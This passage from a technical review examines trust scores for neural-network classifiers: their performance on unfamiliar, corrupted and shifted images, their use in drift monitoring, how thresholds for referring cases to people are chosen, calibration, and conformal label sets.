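A simpler compromise is the absolute distance to the predicted class. In the four rows, it ranks the clear A as safest (0.1), followed by the ambiguous input (0.4975), the wrong label (0.9) and the distant input (100). It works less well when some classes vary much more than others, because correctly classified inputs from a varied class can be far from their neighbours. Shin and Kim found that this kind of distance, combined with confidence, improved the ranking of errors on ImageNet-A for every network they compared. Distance to the whole training set helped less,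 and for a vision transformer it made the ranking worse.

### Tests on unfamiliar images

In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. The clothing had significantly lower trust scores than new digits. The network's confidence was often high even for clothing, and it could classify a shirt as an eight with about 99% confidence.

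They also divided the images using the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an image with the density around its neighbours. The images flagged as outliers averaged a trust score of 0.971, and the rest averaged 1.319. The lower score for outliers is expected from the geometry, but averages don't show how much the two groups overlap. With thousands of images, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

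Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) give more useful figures in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, for separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Confidence | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 24.1 | 82.2 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 21.2 | 95.1 |
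| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 93.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 96.1 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 85.6 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.6 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | 92.4 | 90.7 |

The trust score did better on all four tests with random noise, but on only one of the four with real images. Random noise is an easy test, and most deployed classifiers won't encounter it.

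Even the 82.2% for Gaussian noise is less reassuring than it looks, because at the cut-off that accepted 95% of the digits, the trust score also accepted all of the noise. The network misread only 0.35% of ordinary test digits, so nearly all the digits below the cut-off must have been read correctly, yet they scored lower than the noise. If the noise had scored about 1, it would probably have ranked lower, so the network had probably placed it closer to one digit than to the others, as with the Q.

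*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) used the trust score as a baseline in harder tests, including one where a CIFAR-10 network had to recognize object classes from CIFAR-100 as new. The paper's method did better in every case. It counts the classes of an input's neighbours in several layers and checks whether the counts are typical for inputs with the same predicted label. Like the trust score, these counts don't depend on absolute distance, so a method can improve on the trust score without using absolute distance. The comparison didn't include softmax confidence.

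### Errors on corrupted and shifted data

In many applications the possible labels stay the same but the inputs change, as when a camera lens gets dirty. The task is to find the classifier's mistakes among inputs that are all somewhat unfamiliar. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this on 59 pairs of training and test sets in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*. Some networks were trained on one collection of digits and tested on another, while others were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted ones (CIFAR-10-C).

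The researchers measured trust scores in the logit layer. The table gives the average F1 score for detecting errors. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The table has two columns for each network design.

| Data | Confidence, standard design | Trust score, standard design | Confidence, second design | Trust score, second design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.467 | 0.496 | 0.485 | 0.484 |
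| Office objects | 0.281 | 0.401 | 0.584 | 0.559 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.505 | 0.494 | 0.550 | 0.568 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.692 | 0.717 | 0.741 | 0.737 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.420 | 0.414 | 0.218 | 0.237 |

In every row, which score is better depends on the network design, so the type of shift doesn't settle it. Many of the differences are also small. On the digits, Chen and colleagues also compared six standard designs. The trust score was better on all but the simplest, where confidence had its highest F1, 0.595.

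F1 depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking, and these cut-offs came from unshifted data. A score could get a higher F1 because its cut-off happened to suit the shifted data better.

Neither score came close to the researchers' own method, which had an F1 of 0.881 on digits and 0.872 on CIFAR-10-C with the standard design. That method uses the unlabelled shifted inputs to help train extra networks, then checks where they disagree with the original classifier. It requires a batch of new inputs and more training, whereas a trust score can be computed for one input at a time.

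Shin and Kim compared rankings without cut-offs. The table gives AUROC in percent for ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The ImageNet-C figures are averages calculated from Shin and Kim's results for four groups of corruptions.

| Network | ImageNet-C: confidence | Trust score | Deep kNN | ImageNet-R: confidence | Trust score | Deep kNN |
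|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.6 | 82.9 | 49.2 | 82.7 | 77.6 | 53.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.3 | 78.9 | 62.9 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 62.5 |
| Swin-B | 83.2 | 82.9 | 72.5 | 82.0 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5 | 83.7 | 72.5 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 76.1 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 |

(The paper's summary table gives Deep kNN averages for ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4 that are too low to match these detailed results.)

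The trust score trailed confidence in all ten comparisons, though only slightly in some. Deep kNN was far behind confidence on corrupted photographs. On ImageNet-R, it was slightly ahead for three of the five networks but at least 19 points behind for the other two, so the results are too mixed to conclude that absolute distance generally works on renditions.

The design of the ImageNet-C test partly explains Deep kNN's poor results. Each AUROC covers one type of corruption at one severity, so all the images in a test are about equally corrupted. It therefore doesn't measure how well Deep kNN separates heavily blurred photographs, which cause more errors, from slightly blurred ones. Deep kNN might do better on a realistic mixture of clean and corrupted images.

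On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Deep kNN's average AUROC was 30% for one network and 26% for another, which means that wrong predictions usually looked more familiar than right ones. The trust score did about as well as confidence on the same images, with an AUROC of 78.3% against 79.2% for the first network and 78.9% against 78.7% for the second.

### Monitoring a classifier over time

Jiang and colleagues suggested using trust scores to notice when a classifier's data have drifted. This is easier than recognizing individual unfamiliar inputs, because a small difference in scores can be detected across many inputs. Suppose a new input has a 60% chance of scoring below an old one. That difference is too small to judge a single input, but it would show up in a comparison of 1,000 new inputs with 1,000 old ones, where chance alone would rarely move the percentage more than about 3 points from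 50%.

Delaney and colleagues cite the 2018 paper among work that "found" trust scores useful for detecting shift, but that paper didn't test this use. Their own experiment is better evidence, though a change from digits to clothing is much more abrupt than the drift most companies would need to detect.

A fall in the average score also wouldn't show its cause. The new inputs might be unfamiliar or ambiguous, or the classifier might be receiving more examples of a class that always scores low. Accuracy might not have changed, as with the clean radar images. Some drift makes a classifier worse without changing its trust scores. This would happen to a lender's classifier if a recession made more borrowers default but their applications looked the same as before.

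The company usually wants to know whether accuracy has fallen. Chen and colleagues tested ways of estimating accuracy without labels, but didn't test the trust score. With the standard network design, the estimate from average confidence was off by 35 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, and the estimate from their own method by about 2. The trust score can't be used in the same way as average confidence, because an average ratio of distances isn't an estimate of accuracy.

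A fair test of monitoring would introduce a shift gradually and compare the trust score with average confidence and absolute distance. It would record how many inputs each measure needs before raising an alarm, how often it raises an alarm when accuracy hasn't fallen, and how often it misses a real fall.

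## How is a score turned into a decision to accept or hand over?

A system can accept every prediction whose trust score is above a threshold and hand the rest to a person. The right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a referral. Setting it requires held-out labelled examples, because the score has no fixed meaning.

A trust score is a ratio of distances, not a probability. In the idealised two-class case, the odds that the classifier is right are roughly the score raised to the power of the number of dimensions, so a score of 1.5 means a 60% chance of being right in one dimension, 88% in five and more than 99.9% in twenty. Real features don't fit this case exactly, but a threshold that works in one layer of a network can still be useless in another.

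Pachetti, Del Corso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Few-Shot Conditional Learning* that the score is also hard to interpret because it has no upper limit. Their classifier recognizes equipment for resuscitating newborns by choosing the class whose examples are nearest on average. Because the predicted class is always the nearest, they could invert the ratio to get a number between 0 (a perfect match) and 1 (halfway between two classes). The inverted score is easier to read, but a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of error.

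### The objection to the word "trust"

A prediction at the 90th percentile of trust has a higher trust score than 90% of the others, but one of the NeurIPS reviewers of Jiang and colleagues' paper objected that this doesn't mean it has a 90% chance of being right. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, even a prediction at the 10th percentile is probably right.

The reviewer objected mainly to the name. Trust is normally a person's attitude towards someone or something they rely on, and the method involves no person. After reading the reply, the reviewer still wrote, "I would caution against calling this trust." *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (2023) similarly distinguishes trust, which is subjective, from trustworthiness, which a system has to demonstrate.

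There is evidence that displaying a score can have no effect on people's trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians rated their trust in a program's diagnoses while it displayed its confidence. Their average rating was 6.95 when its confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low. Trust depended far more on agreement, averaging 7.55 when clinicians shared the program's diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't. The program didn't use the 2018 trust score, but displaying that score might have just as little effect. An automatic threshold would send doubtful cases to a person whether or not anyone noticed the score.

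### Choosing the threshold

Setting a threshold requires only a good ranking, because held-out labels show how many errors remain above each possible cut-off.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 held-out predictions are wrong. The system hands over the predictions with the lowest scores first. The last column assumes that an accepted error costs $50, that a referral costs $5 and that the person is always right.

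| Cases handed over | Errors in the last 100 handed over | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | $5,000 |
| 100 | 45 | 55 of 900 | 6.1% | $3,250 |
| 200 | 25 | 30 of 800 | 3.75% | $2,500 |
| 300 | 12 | 18 of 700 | 2.6% | $2,400 |
| 400 | 7 | 11 of 600 | 1.8% | $2,550 |

The 200 lowest-scoring predictions contain 70 of the errors, so accepting the other 800 leaves 30 errors, an error rate of 3.75%. The person also checks 130 predictions that were right. If the 200th-lowest score is 1.2, the system would hand over every future case that scores 1.2 or less.

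At these prices, a referral is worth its cost if the prediction has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, because 10% of $50 is $5. This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues count that paper among the first in the field. The rule doesn't require exact probabilities, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If a referral costs a fifth as much as an error, the system should accept any prediction with more than an 80% chance of being right, whether the chance is 88% or 96%.

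The 10% applies to the error rate among the next cases in line, not among all accepted cases. After 200 referrals, the error rate among accepted cases is only 3.75%, but the next 100 cases contain 12 errors, so handing them over costs $500 and saves $600. The 100 after that contain 7 errors, so handing them over would cost another $500 and save only $350.

If the person reviewing the referred cases gets 4% of them wrong, each referral effectively costs $7, the break-even chance of error rises to 14%, and the system should hand over only 200 cases. The person's error rate may well be higher on referred cases than on ordinary ones, because referred cases are often harder.

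Sometimes staff time limits how many cases people can review. Muric and Minton (2026) choose thresholds for a fixed amount of human review in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, assuming accurate probabilities and a perfect reviewer. Their simulations show diminishing returns from extra review, as in the table, where the first 100 referrals catch 45 errors and the fourth 100 catch seven. With a trust score, a team that can check 20% of cases would set the threshold at the 20th percentile of held-out scores.

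A single threshold treats all errors alike. If missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, the system can use a higher threshold for "healthy" predictions than for "ill" ones, as long as the held-out data has enough errors of each kind to set both thresholds.

### Allowing for chance

The 3.75% error rate is an estimate from 30 errors. If the threshold was fixed in advance, an exact binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 5%. As with choosing among layers, keeping the best of several thresholds makes the estimated error rate too low.

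Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) correct for this in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method searches for the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping the error rate below a chosen target. With 1,000 held-out examples, the search tries ten thresholds, so each gets a tenth of the permitted 5% chance of failure. That raises the upper limit on the error rate for 30 errors in 800 cases to about 5.8%.

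The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with the network's confidence as the ranking, but it works with any ranking. With 5,000 images for choosing the threshold and a target error rate of 2%, the system accepted 85% of the remaining test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. With a weaker ranking, the guarantee would be the same, but the system would accept fewer cases.

Small samples also make the cost calculation uncertain. Twelve errors in 100 cases are consistent with a true error rate from about 6% to 20%, so we can't tell from the invented data whether to hand over 200 cases or 300. The total costs of the two options differ by only $100.

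### Turning scores into probabilities

A single threshold isn't enough when some errors cost more than others. A lender might accept a 5% chance of error on a $500 loan but not on a $50,000 one, so it needs a probability of error for each prediction.

Isotonic regression can use held-out labels to estimate the probability that a prediction is right. It finds the mapping from scores to probabilities that best fits the labels and never decreases as the score rises. If 88% of predictions in one band of scores are right and 85% are right in an equally large band just above it, the mapping gives both bands 86.5%. As *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (2026) explains, the mapping can therefore create ties but never reverse the order of the scores.

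This flexibility makes isotonic regression prone to overfitting small datasets, according to *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026). That paper's software treats any score outside the range it was fitted on as if it were at the nearest end of that range. Trust scores have no upper limit, so a new score of 50 would get the same probability as the highest held-out score, even if that was only 8.

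Chouragui and colleagues used isotonic regression to turn their half-difference of distances into probabilities. They repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of each dataset, using 20% of the data to fit the mapping. For a random forest on CIFAR-10, the calibration error was 1.4%, compared with 3.3% when they mapped the forest's own confidence the same way. For a convolutional network, the gap was much smaller, at 1.1% against 1.3%, and on FashionMNIST the network's own confidence gave a slightly lower error. These results don't show which score ranks errors better.

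A system can also fall back on a more detailed input instead of a person. *VOILA* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about images. It estimates its chance of success by applying isotonic regression to a score other than the trust score, and retrieves a more detailed version of the input only when the expected gain in accuracy justifies the extra resources.

### When the data change

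Thresholds and mappings are both reliable only if new cases resemble the held-out ones. Suppose that errors in the invented example become twice as common at every score. The ranking is as good as before and the system still accepts 800 cases in every 1,000, but 60 of those (7.5%) are now wrong. As with the lender in a recession, the scores stay the same, so they don't reveal the extra errors. In other cases the scores do change. For example, a new camera might move every image away from the training data and the scores towards 1, so that the system hands over far more cases than the staff can check.

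Retraining the classifier can also change the scale of the scores, even if the data stay the same, so the threshold needs to be set again.

Detecting a rise in errors requires recent labels. People label the cases handed over to them, but those cases have low scores, so their labels don't show how many accepted predictions are wrong. A system therefore also needs to send people a random sample of accepted cases to check.

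### Sets of labels

A classifier can also return a set of labels that probably includes the right one, instead of accepting or rejecting a single label. Conformal prediction, the field where the trust score's ratio first appeared, can guarantee that the sets include the right label in, say, 90% of cases. This guarantee, called marginal coverage, is an average over all cases. If 90% of patients are easy to diagnose and 10% are hard, sets that always include the right label for the easy patients and never for the hard ones would still meet it. Conditional coverage would require 90% for every kind of patient, but no method can guarantee that exactly without assumptions about the data.

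Kaur and colleagues use trust scores to get closer to it. They start from a standard method that gives each label a number, the total probability of all labels the classifier ranks above it. If the classifier gives a photograph 70% for fox, 20% for dog and 8% for wolf, their numbers are 0, 0.7 and 0.9. The method returns every label whose number is no higher than a cut-off, so a cut-off of 0.8 would return fox and dog. The standard method uses held-out examples to set one cut-off for all images.

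These sets missed the right label most often when the classifier was confident but ranked the right label low. That rank is unknown for a new image, so the method uses the trust score as a substitute. The two are only moderately related, with a rank correlation of −0.53 on ImageNet and −0.29 on the dataset where it was weakest. The cut-off varies with both confidence and trust score, according to a 21-term polynomial fitted to held-out examples.

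They tested it on ImageNet, Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of scene) and a version of each, marked LT, in which some classes are rare. To measure conditional coverage, they divided the test images into 40 groups by confidence and trust score and averaged how far each group's coverage was from 90%.

| Dataset | Average gap, standard | Average gap, with trust scores | Labels per set, standard | Labels per set, with trust scores |
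|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.4 points | 4.4 points | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet-LT | 4.5 | 2.2 | 50.4 | 58.6 |
| Places365 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| Places365-LT | 5.6 | 1.7 | 43.5 | 37.1 |

Coverage became more even on all four datasets, but the label sets for ImageNet became five times as large. With a variant of the standard method that penalises long sets, coverage improved similarly, but the average set grew only from 3.0 labels to 5.8. When the researchers grouped images by the rank of the right label instead of by trust score, the coverage gap on ImageNet fell from 33 points to 24, so coverage was still very uneven.

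The results were weaker on Fitzpatrick 17k, a set of clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions. Coverage for the worst-served skin type rose from 86% to 87%, which is within the margin of error, and the average set grew from 27 conditions to 30, which is too many to be much help to a doctor.

It is also unclear how much the trust score contributed, because the researchers didn't test a version that used confidence alone.

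The guarantee is narrower than the paper claims. The paper's corollary states 90% coverage for every combination of a confidence band and a trust band, but the formula behind it handles the two kinds of band separately. Suppose there are two confidence bands and two trust bands, forming four equally large groups. Coverage could be 100% where confidence and trust are both low or both high, and 80% in the other two groups. Every band would then average 90%, as the theory requires, but half the images would get only 80%. The experiments use the polynomial instead of bands, in which case the theory guarantees 90% coverage overall but not within any particular band.

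A system could accept cases whose set contains a single label and hand over the rest. But 90% coverage overall doesn't mean that 90% of the single-label sets are right, so this rule would need its own check on held-out data.

### Documented uses

Little published evidence shows what happens when a low trust score sends a case to a person. The closest example is a labelling experiment in *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* (Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The system looked for images whose predictions had a trust score below 1 and confidence between 65% and 95%. In each of 20 rounds, a person labelled 15 of these images and the system retrained the classifier on them. On corrupted images of digits and clothing, accuracy rose more than when the person labelled 15 random images.

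The trust score may not be why the classifier improved. The system also trained on distorted copies of the images it selected, but not of the randomly chosen ones. The researchers didn't try the simpler method of labelling the images with the lowest confidence. Their rule also treated any prediction above 95% confidence as safe, so it missed the most overconfident mistakes. They measured whether the labels improved the classifier, not whether handing over cases reduced the errors that reached users.

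Pachetti and colleagues' adapted score was better at showing which types of equipment were hard to classify than at judging individual predictions. It flagged too many predictions as unreliable, which they attribute to having only five examples per class. Alibi's guide suggests using a low trust score as a warning but reports no results from doing so.

Studies of other scores have also relied on existing records. *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI* rejected 19% of 2,303 images using a score based on repeated runs of the network with random parts switched off. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) simulated sending doubtful diagnoses to a clinician by comparing them with diagnoses already on file. Such a simulation can show how many errors would have reached a clinician, but not how many the clinician would have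 corrected.
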